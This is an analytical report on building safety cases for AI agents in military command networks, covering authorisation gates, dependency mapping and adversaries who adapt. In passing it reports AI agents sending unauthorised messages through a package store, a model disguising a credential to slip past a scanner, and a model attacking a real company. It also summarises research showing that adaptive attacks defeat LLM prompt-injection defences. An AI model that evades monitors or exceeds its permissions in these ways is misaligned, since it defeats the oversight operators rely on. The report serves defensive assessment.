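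There is only weak evidence that the locks on nuclear weapons work. No unauthorised nuclear explosion has ever happened, but nobody is publicly known to have tried to set off a stolen weapon that had a lock.

The best-known controversy over how a command used its locks involves the Minuteman missile. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and later a critic of American nuclear policy, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept the missiles' unlock codes set to eight zeros until 1977. He said the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock delaying a legitimate one in wartime. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that no such code had ever been used to enable a Minuteman missile. The public record does not show who was right.

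If Blair was right, the organisation that owned the locks made them useless, even though they worked as designed. The three-unit gate has the same weakness. If someone changed its cap from 3 to 20, the proof would still hold, because the program would still refuse any request above its cap. A safety case for the gate therefore needs evidence about the current setting and who can change it, and an assessor should be able to read the setting from the live system.

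Britain avoided the problem by leaving code locks off its Trident submarines, because an enemy attack could destroy everyone able to send a code. The government chose to rely on the crews' discipline instead. This raises the risk of misuse but lowers the risk that a legitimate order fails.

### What limits cost

Planners face the same trade-off with agents. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) argue that tighter containment reduces both the damage an agent can do and what it can accomplish, and they call finding the tightest workable limit the designer's central challenge. They also warn that too much filtering can withhold critical information from an agent. They offer no measurements, but in one simulated setting Muruaga's gateway lowered agents' completion rate on legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points, which suggests the size of the loss.

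Limiting what a well-behaved agent can see can make it dangerous. Suppose the force withholds convoy positions from the planning agent so that an enemy who captured the agent could not learn them. The agent might then send the three nearest drones to watch a bridge, unaware that they were a convoy's only cover. The gate would pass the order because it would be within the cap.

Limits can also lead agents to look for ways around them. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Anthropic's January incident happened after the model had been unable to abort its task. A planning agent is in a similar position if a gate keeps refusing its sound orders. Raftari recommends giving every agent a permitted way to stop, report that it is blocked or ask for help. This takes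 little effort and should be part of any gate's design.

Huang and Zhou note that users who face too many approval requests start to click "approve" by reflex. Suppose that a faulty plan would send all 12 drones in the worked network to the wrong place. Without the gate, the expected number sent is 0.5 × 0.4 × 12 = 2.4. With the gate, the agent needs four authorisations for three drones each. If officers and the control station judge each request independently, the expected number remains 2.4, but the chance that all 12 are sent falls from 20% to about 0.2%. If four requests in a row lead the officers to approve everything, the expected number doubles to 4.8, though the chance that all 12 are sent is 2.6%, still well below the 20% without the gate.

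Lost communications are a more serious problem in war. If each authorisation had a 90% chance of getting through enemy jamming, a commander who urgently needed 12 drones would get all four required authorisations through at the first attempt only 66% of the time. An enemy who could not defeat the gate might instead jam the officer's link to it. The force could let the cap rise to 12 whenever contact is lost, but then the enemy could raise the cap by jamming. The safety case therefore has to count any emergency exception to a limit as part of the agent's command reach.

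Even with perfect communications, a gate checks only whether an order is authorised, not whether it is wise. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and a planning agent could confuse two villages in the same way. Checking orders one at a time also misses their combined effect. OpenAI saw a model disguise a credential to get it past a scanner, in steps that could each look acceptable alone. In the worked network, four approved orders could each move three drones out of the northern sector for a good reason and together leave it undefended.

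OpenAI then introduced a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause the work. The first version was deliberately cautious, and the company has since tuned it to interrupt less often. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but that is a short time to judge whether the tuning went too far.

### Army Cyber Command's loosening guardrails

The US Army is already adjusting limits in this way. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that a task force set up in April now has agents for every role in a Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends military networks. The agents do not direct guns or drones. They train in a sandbox, where people check and retrain them, and then work in the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), said on 12 October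 that none of them "have strayed to this point". He credited tight guardrails, which the command plans to reduce gradually as the agents learn.

Armies extend trust to soldiers in much the same way. The method keeps early mistakes where they do little damage, and it lets the command tighten the limits again if an agent does badly.

A good record under tight guardrails is hard to use in a safety case because the agent might behave well with more freedom or might only have lacked the opportunity to behave badly. Jarmak proposes widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a single class of action, carrying no evidence over from one class to another, and keeping a permanent minimum of human approval. Under that rule, a year of accurate network analysis would not count as evidence when a command considered letting an agent change firewall settings. The January memorandum's 30-day target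 for new models could also lead to the model behind an agent being replaced several times a year, so the agent's record, unlike a soldier's, may come from a model no longer in use.

To use Eubank's statement that no agent has strayed, an assessor would also need to know how many runs it covers and how the command would have noticed an agent straying. If the command had reviewed 3,000 runs and found no straying, it could say with 95% confidence that agents stray in less than about 0.1% of runs, but only under the guardrails in force at the time. The method of detection matters because Anthropic searched for exactly this kind of event and missed one, and neither of the first two affected organisations it reached had detected the intrusion.

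Some guardrails are much easier to loosen safely than others. In the worked network, the force could raise the gate's cap in steps:

| Cap per authorisation | Most units that can act | Expected units from one bad tasking | Authorisations needed to task all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 12 | 12 | 2.4 | 2 |
| No cap | 20 | 2.8 | 1 |

Each increase in the cap exposes more units and saves the officers some work, and both amounts are known in advance. An officer who raised the cap from 3 to 6 could replace the old claim with a new one the same day, because only the number in the proof would change. The effects of reducing human review are harder to predict. If the command stopped checking half of the agent's plans, the probability of the first link would no longer be 0.5, and testers would have to measure that link again before anyone could recalculate the expected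 reach.

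## Whether the map of dependencies can be complete enough

Every figure so far for the example network depends on its three links being the only ones. People build real dependency models from records, scans and interviews, any of which can miss links. A missing link weakens the evidence on both sides of the dispute, because a blast-radius estimate counts only the routes on the map and a gate limits only the orders that pass through it.

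### How a dependency model misses a link

Sometimes nobody records a link between systems. An engineer might connect the planning agent to the fire-control system for a trial and forget to disconnect it. The design documents would omit the connection because it was never part of the design.

Other links exist only some of the time. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) gives the example of an air-gapped machine, which has no network connection but receives data on removable media that people carry to it. An inspector on an ordinary day would correctly report the machine as disconnected. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached its target network on such media. A technician's laptop could similarly connect a gun battery to the planning agent's network for an hour a month.

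An agent can also gain a link through somebody's permissions. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026), based on interviews with ten AI governance practitioners and experts, reports that agents in companies usually run with the access of whoever created them. One interviewee, in healthcare, described how a colleague with access to patient records could build an agent and share it, which would give its other users access to the records too. If a fire-support officer built an agent that could submit fire missions and shared it with the planning staff, the planning agent might be able to request a fire mission through it, and a scan would show no new connection. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they report what practitioners fear but give no figures for how often it happens.

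Agents can create links that no person planned, as OpenAI's did in July when they exchanged messages through a package store. They may also start other agents, each adding a new node with its own links. Takashita modelled the agents as a population. If each agent asks to start b others and a supervisor approves a share p of the requests, each agent produces bp new ones on average. The population dies out if that average is below 1 and may grow without limit if it is above 1. With eight requests per agent, the simulated population passed 100,000 in 21% of runs when the supervisor approved 13.8% of requests, and in none when the supervisor approved 11.3%. A supervisor who refused six requests in seven could therefore still lose control. A total cap of 4,096 agents stopped the growth in every run, even when each agent produced two others on average.

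Finally, a dependency can run through a person. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the think tank IAPS, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that systems which rank targets and courses of action shape a commander's choice before the commander makes it. They warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, especially under time pressure. Suppose an officer reads the planning agent's recommendation and telephones the gun battery. No computer record connects the officer's order to the agent, but the agent's recommendation still led to it. Testers could estimate the strength of this link by planting bad recommendations in an exercise and counting the spoken orders that result.

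### One unrecorded link in the worked network

Suppose the forgotten trial connection exists, and the fire-control system accepts half of the bad orders that arrive through it. The guns now act on a bad order unless both routes fail. The old route, through the order service, fails with probability 0.95 and the new one with probability 0.5, so the guns act with probability 1 − (0.95 × 0.5) = 0.525, up from 0.05. The expected number of units is 0.2 × 12 + 0.525 × 8 = 6.6.

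| Figure for one bad tasking | Recorded links only | With the unrecorded link |
|---|---|---|
| Expected units | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Network-wide mean | 33% | 36% |
| Chance that 8 or more units act | 23% | 62% |
| Chance that 12 or more units act | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that all 20 units act | 2% | 11% |
| Most units that can act, no gate | 20 | 20 |
| Expected units with the three-unit gate | 0.6 | 4.6 |
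| Most units that can act with the gate | 3 | 11 |

Some of these figures change little or not at all when the new link is added. The network-wide mean rises by only three percentage points because the link changes one of the sixteen entries in the table of probabilities. The chance that 12 or more units act stays the same because the drones alone account for it and their route has not changed. An officer who used that figure to measure serious failure would see no difference, although the chance of the whole force moving had risen more than fivefold.

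The gate's claimed limit no longer holds. The gate still allows no more than three units through the order service, but the eight guns can now act without any authorisation, so 11 units can move.

The unrecorded link also makes measured reach less useful for comparing safeguards. Making drone operators confirm orders by voice cuts the expected number of units reached by 64% on the recorded map, but by only 27%, from 6.6 to 4.8, when the extra link is included. Voice confirmation is still better than giving officers more time to review plans, which would leave the number at 5.3, but the recorded map overstates its benefit. The best change would be to disconnect the unrecorded link, but an officer working from the recorded map would not know to consider it.

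### How many links mapping tools miss

Software can search for unrecorded dependencies by watching network traffic. Orion, which Microsoft researchers helped develop in 2008, looked for typical delays between messages to different services. NSDMiner, published in 2012, looked for servers that contacted another machine while still answering a request. In a trial on Microsoft's corporate network, Orion missed two of 53 known dependencies. On a university department's network in 2011, it missed 42 of 108, while NSDMiner missed between 11 and 17. A miss rate from one network is a poor guide to the rate on another. The university's list of 108 dependencies may also have been incomplete, since the IT staff had almost no documentation and had not known about some of them.

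More recent tools have not settled whether the map can be complete enough. *Fast and Configurable Detection of Device Dependencies in Network Traffic*, by Dusil, Husák and Sadlek, describes a machine-learning classifier trained to recognise dependencies from records of which devices contacted each other. The classifier found 95% of the dependencies in traffic from a Czech university campus, but only 37% to 69% in six networks from a 2019 cyber-defence exercise, which probably resemble a command network under attack more closely. In a harder test on one of the exercise networks, the classifier had to learn from earlier traffic and find dependencies in later traffic. It found 16% with its standard settings and 38% after much longer training.

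Even these figures may overstate the tool's value in a safety case. Dusil and colleagues counted a dependency as real only if it appeared at least ten times in the traffic, so a link that a force used once a month would not count as missed. They also found that an earlier prototype owed its high scores mainly to programming faults. The prototype stored each dependency twice, once in each direction, so the same pair could appear in both the training data and the test. An assessor who cites a tool's detection rate therefore needs to know how its developers counted dependencies.

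Address translation is a worse problem for mapping dependencies. A gateway that translates addresses replaces a machine's own address with a shared one, as a home router does, so an observer sees traffic to the gateway and not to the machine behind it. *Retrofitting Service Dependency Discovery in Distributed Systems* (Landau, Blanken and colleagues, 2025) compares its own tool with three existing ones on three test applications, each with between 16 and 34 dependencies.

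| Where address translation happens | Dependencies found by three existing tools | Dependencies found by the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 52–100% | 71–100% |
| On the machines that run the services | 0–88% | 71–100% |
| Also on a gateway outside the tools' control | 0–19% | 71–100% |

In the last setting, only one existing tool found any real links, and it also reported false ones, which made up about three-quarters of its reported links on one application. A command network that joins several services' or allies' systems through gateways could be similar, and an assessor using such a tool there would have a map that missed most of the real links and included some false ones.

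The new tool avoids the problem by inserting an identifier into a packet on one machine and looking for it on the next. Landau and colleagues report that it found every dependency in two of the applications but missed 29% in the third. It missed some because it started from one process and never reached three groups of services that had no connection to it. It missed others because the services exchanged no traffic during the test, a limitation of any tool that watches traffic. For most of a peacetime year, such a tool would not detect a link that carries only emergency fire missions.

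A busy network can also be hard to map. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported in *Impact of Network Activity Levels on the Performance of Passive Network Service* (2015) that all but one of the methods they studied became less accurate as activity rose. An assessor might therefore get the most accurate map in a quiet week, when fewer links are in use.

Even a good tool is unlikely to find every link in a network. If it found each link independently with a probability of 95%, its chance of finding all 100 links in a network would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An estimate of the expected number of units that would move might still be roughly accurate if the missing links were weak, but a claim that no more than three units can move would be false if the tool missed one strong link that went around the gate.

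Testers can send their own signals instead of waiting for traffic. Zand, Vigna and colleagues (2014) marked traffic with a recognisable pattern and looked for it elsewhere, which let them keep false reports as low as they wanted. They note that earlier active methods were hard to apply, and they tried their own in a small university laboratory. Sending false taskings from the planning agent in a command network is a similar method, but it covers only the routes the testers think to try. Listing every source from which the fire-control system would accept an order would help, because a team could then find the forgotten connection without knowing that the planning agent was involved.

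An assessor can also compare two independently made maps to estimate how many links both missed, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by netting it twice. Suppose one team lists 40 links from permissions, another finds 30 in live traffic, and 24 appear on both lists. The traffic team found 24 of the permissions team's 40, or 60%. If it found the same share of all links, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. The two maps together contain 46, so about four are still missing. The estimate would be too low if some links were hard for both teams to see, such as an officer's telephone call.

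The Pentagon would first need to know which agents it has. Its staff reportedly built 100,000 or more office agents in five weeks, and few of these are likely to appear among the 300 or so AI projects from which its auditors drew their October sample. No public audit appears to have measured the completeness of the department's records of its agents or of the links between them. Nearly all of Elsayed and Jones's interviewees agreed that an organisation has to start with an inventory of what agents exist, who owns them and where they run.

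### What a single inspection misses

How quickly a map goes out of date depends on how the network changes. Takashita measures this by dividing a network into two parts and counting the links between them in two ways. The instantaneous cut is the number of links an inspector would see at one moment. The temporal cut is the number of different links that appear during a period, which is how many a defender would have to block to keep the parts separate throughout.

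A map of a network at one moment can miss paths that form over time. In a network of four machines, machines 0 and 1 form one half and machines 2 and 3 the other. At even steps, 0 is connected to 1 and 2 to 3. At odd steps, 0 is connected to 2 and 1 to 3. An inspector who looks at an even step sees no connection between the halves and has nothing to block, but a message can pass from 0 to 1 at that step and from 1 to 3 at the next.

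Takashita simulated the same rotating design with 16,384 machines and a cycle of 14 steps. Two permanent links joined the two halves of the network, and the rotating links connected them at only one step in the cycle. An inspector would usually see only the two permanent links, but a defender would have to block 8,194 links to separate the halves, about 4,100 times as many. A defender who knew the schedule exactly could block the links only when they were live, holding about 590 blocks on average, but this defence was useless if its timing was off by a single step.

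Real networks can change far less. Takashita also used public records to count the links around selected groups of the independently run networks that make up the internet. In daily snapshots from 1997 to 2000, the number of different links seen over two years was 1.8 to 2.0 times the number in a typical snapshot. In monthly snapshots from 2024 to 2026, the ratio was 1.5 to 1.6. Both figures leave out links to networks that joined after the first snapshot.

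The rotating design proves that there is no general limit on how much a snapshot can miss, although few armed forces would choose such a design for their command networks. Its figure follows from the arithmetic of the schedule, so the simulation adds little evidence. The internet result shows that one large network changed slowly enough for a snapshot to include at least half of the links that appeared over two years. That is reassuring for someone planning how many firewalls to buy, but it does not help an assessor who needs to know that no link bypasses a gate. Takashita also cautions that company networks may change faster, and the network of a force that moves its headquarters every few days probably changes faster still.

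If a link is open for one day in a cycle of T days, an inspector who watches for w days in a row, starting on a random day, sees it with probability w/T. For example, if a maintenance link to the fire-control system opened one day in every 14, a four-day exercise would have a 29% chance of including that day. To be sure of seeing the link, testers would have to watch for a full cycle, and they would first need to know how long the cycle was.

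### Checking every path that the code allows

An assessor can work out what a system's code would let it do, instead of watching what it does. Takashita built a checker for a trading application in which an AI component must not place orders. The developer lists the dangerous functions and, for each point where outside input enters the program, the functions that input may reach. The checker then traces which parts of the code can call which others. It reports a fault if an entry point can reach a function it has no permission for, or if the code writes to a destination that is not on the list.

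The application had previously relied on a search for forbidden function names, but the list of names was out of date. It included "place_order", which no longer appeared in the code, and omitted the two functions that placed orders. When Takashita deliberately added eight holes to a copy of the program, the new checker caught all eight and the name search caught two. The six it missed included a call through an intermediate function and a call under a different name.

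This is good evidence that the name search was weak, because each of its six misses is a working counterexample. It is weaker evidence that the checker is reliable, because the same person wrote the checker and chose the holes. Even if the holes had been a random sample, catching all eight would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a checker that catches only about 69% of such holes.

Takashita ran a more realistic test by using the checker unchanged on a second program, a note-taking application with 38 exposed functions. The checker reported that three of them could reach a dangerous capability, but at least 11 could. It had failed to follow one kind of message between parts of the program and had not recognised one way of naming a module. After an afternoon's repairs it found all 11, though only a better checker could show whether there were others. The first run matters most to an assessor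 because it shows what a tool may miss on a system its developer has not seen. A command network contains many such systems, often written by different contractors in different languages.

Lists of forbidden tools for agents have the same weakness as lists of forbidden names. Takashita had a commercial coding agent list and classify its own tools in one session. It had 143, of which 43 were visible at the start and the rest only after a search. One of the visible tools was a shell, which runs any command. For each of ten kinds of effect, such as writing a file or reaching the network, Takashita removed every tool that produced it except the shell. Five of the effects remained possible, and the other five needed a credential that the shell did not have. The agent classified its tools from their descriptions, and nobody checked its answers, but the results suggest that withholding a credential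 is a better safeguard than removing a tool from a list.

Takashita worked alone and built both the software and the rotating simulation. Takashita acknowledges that nobody else has yet tried to refute the paper's argument.

### Counting the unknown flaws an attacker would need

Supporters of estimates reply that although an assessor cannot list flaws nobody has found, they can count how many of them an attacker would need. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) proposed this measure and called it k-zero-day safety. A zero-day is a software flaw that defenders do not know about, and k is the number of different zero-days an attacker would need to compromise a given part of the network. *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, by Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues, explains that a larger k is safer because one attacker is less likely to have several different unknown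 flaws that all work on the same network at the same time.

In the worked network, an enemy who controlled the planning agent would need one unknown flaw, in the order service, to get past the gate and move a fourth unit, so k is 1. The force might try to raise k by having the gate sign each order it approves and the two stations refuse any order without a valid signature. But an enemy who found a flaw in the gate could get a bad order signed, and the stations would accept it, so k would still be 1.

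According to Albanese and colleagues, k-zero-day safety assumes a complete attack graph, a diagram of every sequence of steps an attacker could take through the network. It therefore allows for unknown flaws in the systems on the graph, but not for links that the graph omits. Albanese and colleagues also say that calculating the exact value of k is intractable, meaning that no known method can do it in reasonable time for large networks.

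If the map omitted the forgotten trial connection, the assessor would calculate that k is 1 whether or not orders were signed. Without signatures, the true figure would be 0, because an enemy could send an order straight to the fire-control system without using any flaw. With signatures, 1 would be correct, because the enemy's order would be unsigned and would be accepted only if the enemy exploited a flaw in the fire-control system's check. Signatures therefore do not raise k in this example, but they stop the unrecorded link from lowering it. The count would not cover an enemy who stole the signing key, which requires no software flaw, or measure how easily an attacker could find the flaws it does include.

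Signatures also reduce how much of the network an assessor has to map. The assessor needs every link and its probability to calculate expected units, and every route from the agent to any unit to show that nothing bypasses a gate in the order service. If each station refuses unsigned orders, unrecorded routes to it no longer matter, and the assessor can concentrate on the station's own check, the signing key and any way of reaching the guns that avoids the station. In the worked network, the maximum number of units that could act under one authorisation would fall from 11 back to 3.

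The officer who telephones the gun battery would still bypass the check. The force could prevent this by telling crews to refuse any spoken mission without an authorisation number from the gate. But crews would then also refuse genuine orders whenever the gate was down, which could happen during an attack.

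## Whether an estimate survives an adversary who adapts

Even if the assessor has found every link in the worked network and measured each probability correctly, the figure of 2.8 units only describes what happens when somebody sends one bad order and stops. An enemy who has broken into the network or hijacked the planning agent can watch an order fail, change it and send it again, and so could an agent that caused harm of its own accord. The enemy can also study the defences and attack where they are weakest.

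### Opponents who choose after seeing the defence

Risk analysts met this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US Department of Homeland Security began to assess terrorism with methods that engineers had developed for nuclear reactor accidents. One common method multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that this formula can mislead planners about where to spend on defence. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, explained that a terrorist, unlike a reactor, may do research or read the defender's analysis before choosing what to attack.

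In their main example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an unprepared defender. The defender can prepare fully for one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or partly for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker simply picks the plan more likely to succeed, B, preparing fully for B leaves 60,000 expected deaths, while preparing partly for both leaves 120,000.

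Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Preparing for B alone now leads to 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000 expected deaths, while preparing partly for both leads to 144,000. The defender's 30% and 60% estimates were correct in both cases, but the best defence changed because the attacker could learn something the defender did not know.

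Keeping the analysis secret would not help in that example, because the attacker never sees it. An attacker who does see it can make it wrong. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood and an attacker who always picks the middle one, assuming that the defender has prepared for the top two and that the bottom two would fail. The attacks the defender ranked most likely then have no chance of happening.

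Brown and Cox were responding to Ezell and colleagues, who had claimed that probabilities for terrorism do not differ fundamentally from those for natural hazards or engineered systems. Invented examples are enough to refute such a general claim, but they cannot show how often the formula misleads real planners.

A blast-radius estimate avoids the formula's weakest part because it assumes that the enemy has already taken the node, so nobody has to guess whether an attack will come. But each link probability is still the chance that an attempt succeeds, and Brown and Cox show that this chance depends on how patient the attacker is. Suppose the gun crews accept 5% of bad orders on most nights and 55% on the one night in ten when they are exhausted. The average is 10%, so the worked network's figure for that link is correct. But an enemy who waits for the bad night has a 55% chance of success,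 and one bad order then moves 4.6 units on average instead of 2.8.

Past results can also mislead when skilled and unskilled attackers chose different targets. In another of Brown and Cox's invented cases, 46% of attacks of one type had succeeded and only 11% of another, so a defender would probably strengthen the first. But elite attackers had used the first type almost exclusively. They succeeded half the time with it and ten times in 11 with the second, and ordinary attackers also succeeded twice as often with the second. In the worked network, the fire-control link might look strong at 0.1 partly because the best testers spent their week on the drones.

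### Ten tries at each link

Repeated attempts alone make an estimate based on single tries much too low. If an enemy can try a link n times, and each try independently has chance p of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten tries, the link from the planning agent to the order service rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the drone link from 0.4 to 0.994, and the fire-control link from 0.1 to 0.65. The expected number of units is then 0.999 × (0.994 × 12 + 0.65 × 8), or about 17 of 20.

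| Tries at each link | Expected units | Chance that all 20 act | Most units that can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2% | 20 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 9% | 20 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 37% | 20 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 65% | 20 |
| 20 | 19.0 | 88% | 20 |

In this calculation, the enemy keeps each gain. Once the order service has accepted a bad tasking, the enemy can reword it for the gun crews without persuading the order service again. An enemy who had to start from the planning agent each time would still move 13.9 units on average with ten taskings.

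The worst case stays at 20 however many times the enemy tries, because it already assumes that every link passes the order. A safety case that has to cover an enemy can therefore cite the worst case unchanged. It can cite an expected figure only if it also states how many tries the figure assumes and gives evidence that something stops the enemy after that many. The claim "fewer than three units on average" holds for a software fault that produces one bad tasking, but it is false for an enemy with two tries at each link.

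Real tries are unlikely to be independent. A crew that has just rejected a strange fire mission may look harder at the next one, while an enemy who sees why an order failed may write a better one. Detection matters more than this dependence. If each rejected fire mission had a 20% chance of leading the staff to cut the agent off, the chance that the guns act within ten tries would fall from 65% to 34%. If software cut the agent off after a single rejection, the chance would return to 10%.

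Such a lockout would be an enforced limit, and the small estimate would depend on it. Leaving the decision to staff would be weaker, because a hijacked agent could send ten orders before anyone intervened. But an enemy could exploit the lockout to put the planning agent out of action during an attack, just by making it send one absurd order.

### The best change may depend on the enemy

Measured reach was most useful for comparing changes, since an error in the first link altered every option by the same proportion. Repeated tries don't affect every option equally, because they raise low probabilities much more than high ones. The table below compares voice confirmation for drone orders, removal of the link between the order service and the guns, and a version of the three-unit gate whose count resets once a day instead of with each authorisation. It assumes that all the tries happen on one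 day.

| Change | Expected units, one try | Expected units, ten tries | Most units that can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 17.1 | 20 |
| Voice confirmation for drones | 1.0 | 13.0 | 20 |
| No link to the fire-control system | 2.4 | 11.9 | 12 |
| Gate with a cap of three units a day | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3 |

Voice confirmation is much better than removing the fire-control link if the enemy gets only one try, but worse from the ninth try onwards. An officer who relied on the single-try figures would pay for voice confirmation and leave the guns exposed to an enemy who keeps trying.

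Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option whose worst expected result is least bad across the probabilities the defender cannot rule out. If the force does not know whether an enemy would get one try or ten, that rule favours removing the fire-control link rather than requiring voice confirmation, even though the force would lose the agent's help with the guns. Cox and colleagues had also suggested models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. An assessor could do this for the worked network in an afternoon, but would have to know what the enemy can see and how long the enemy can wait.

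The gate does best under either assumption, even with the original cap of three drones per authorisation. With that cap, an enemy who submitted ten bad plans would get about five approved and move about six drones on average. The daily cap lowers the average to 1.2. The enemy can still submit plans until an officer approves one, but can then order only three drones that day, and the station accepts 40% of such orders. The gate counts every order it sends towards the cap, including those the station rejects.

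### Defences that passed fixed tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that AI defences look much better against a fixed set of attacks than against attackers who adapt. It re-examined 12 published defences for language models. Some aim to stop users from extracting harmful content, and others aim to stop hostile text, such as an email that an agent reads, from taking control of the model. Most of the original developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically tested against a list of known attacks or with general-purpose attack software that nobody had adjusted to the defence.

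Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences and did not limit their computing budget. They used automated search and human attackers, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The human attackers succeeded in every scenario they took part in.

The study gave its attackers unlimited computing, so it is weak evidence of how much effort a real enemy would need. It also tested each defence alone, while a command network would probably use several. But a foreign intelligence service is more like these attackers than like a fixed list of attacks. If the 0.5 for the planning agent's link had come from testing it against a standard list of hostile messages, an assessor should treat that figure as a lower bound on what a determined enemy could achieve.

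Some later designs do not depend on the model resisting attack. Muruaga's gateway and the proof-carrying contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues, both from 2026, check the model's actions in case an attacker has already fooled it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) reported tests of a worm driven by AI agents that worked out a separate attack for each machine. The worm copied itself to an average of 61.8% of an isolated 33-machine network, which the researchers had seeded with common vulnerabilities.

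### Live attacks on military systems

The Pentagon also produces estimates of how well its systems would resist attack. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in May 2025 that the department was developing "scorecards" to rate the cybersecurity of weapon systems in the combatant commands. Pentagon engineers have also built software that maps the paths an attacker could take through an aircraft's systems, according to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The director's office assesses for Congress and the defence secretary whether weapons work in realistic conditions.

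Live tests have often contradicted confident estimates. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reported that testers with fairly simple tools had taken control of weapon systems whose managers believed them to be secure. DOT&E reported for the same year that its red teams were finding the Defense Department's networks harder to breach. But according to *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019), DOT&E judged that these improvements were not outpacing adversaries, who kept finding ways to counter the fixes.

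DOT&E assessed the survivability of 12 systems in fiscal 2025 and rated six as survivable, two as partly survivable and four as not survivable, mainly because of weaknesses to cyberattack. Over the previous nine years it had rated 30% of systems as survivable. The rise to 50% may be due to chance, because with 12 systems the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 79%. Survivability also covers physical threats such as missiles, so these ratings do not measure command reach.

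They are also incomplete. DOT&E judged ten of 26 test programmes that year to be inadequate or only partly adequate, and the limitations it listed include networks and subsystems that testers were not allowed to attack. Comparing a system's estimated reach with how far a red team got would be more useful here, but DOT&E puts much of the detail about individual systems in classified reports.

DOT&E wants test programmes to check their simulations against physical results, and in fiscal 2025 it rejected one test plan and one master plan that lacked the resources to do so. It also warned that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the department can develop validated models of them. The probabilities in a blast-radius estimate could become outdated in the same way, because testers measure them against the enemy they know how to imitate at the time.

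### Worst-case reach without a model of the attacker

Supporters of estimates can reply that an assessor who cites only the worst case doesn't need to predict what the enemy will do. The worst case does avoid the need for probabilities, but in the worked example it affects the whole force. Reducing it requires changing the design to enforce a limit, such as by removing the fire-control link or adding a gate.

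The worst case also depends on where the enemy starts. Tyagi and Murugesan's network-wide mean gives every starting point equal weight, which suits an intruder who lands on a random machine. In the worked network, one bad order moves an average of 2.8 units if it starts at the planning agent, 5.6 at the order service, 8 at the fire-control system and 12 at the drone control station. Weighting these equally gives a mean of 7.1 units, but an enemy who can choose would take the drone control station and move 12.

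If a gate capped the planning agent at three units a day, an enemy who knew about the cap would have more reason to attack the drone control station directly, because the station's orders to the drones do not pass through the gate. The claim about the agent would remain true, but the force might be no safer. To make a claim about the enemy, a command would have to calculate the worst case for every node that an enemy could take over.

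Somebody also has to judge which nodes those are. Brown and Cox approve of how US military planners examine worst-case attacks, which are based on the adversary's capabilities. Planners then don't have to guess the adversary's intentions, which is harder, but they can still underestimate its capabilities. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks through radio signals caused critical disruptions to missions. An assessor who thought that attackers could enter only through computer terminals would have left those attacks out of the worst case.

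### Red teams as a source of new figures

The other reply is that red teams can adapt as an enemy would, so a command can keep its figures current by attacking itself. This works well when the attacks succeed. If a red team gets past the gun crews on its third try, the command learns that this link is weaker than it thought and can raise the link's estimated probability of failure the same day. The command learns much less if the team fails. The developers whose defences Nasr and colleagues defeated had also seen their own attacks fail.

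The quality of the red team therefore matters, and DOT&E has doubted for years that the Pentagon has enough good ones. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* describes 49 assessments in fiscal 2022 and says shortages of people and resources limited how well red teams could imitate nation-states. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from the 2025 report, still calls for more red-team staff and for expertise in attack and defence methods that use AI. It also says DOT&E will study the effects of recent cuts to the testing workforce.

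Speed is another difficulty. DOT&E said that the services' test agencies could not keep up with constant software changes in the systems US cyber forces use, and that the services continued to field capabilities with insufficient testing. An AI agent whose model changed every 30 days would need about 12 assessments a year, so a programme that carries out 49 a year could cover only four such agents. Assessing one agent should take less work than assessing a whole command, so the programme might cover several times as many, but that would still be few for a department that plans a common network of agents.

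## Whether people can assess an agent more capable than they are

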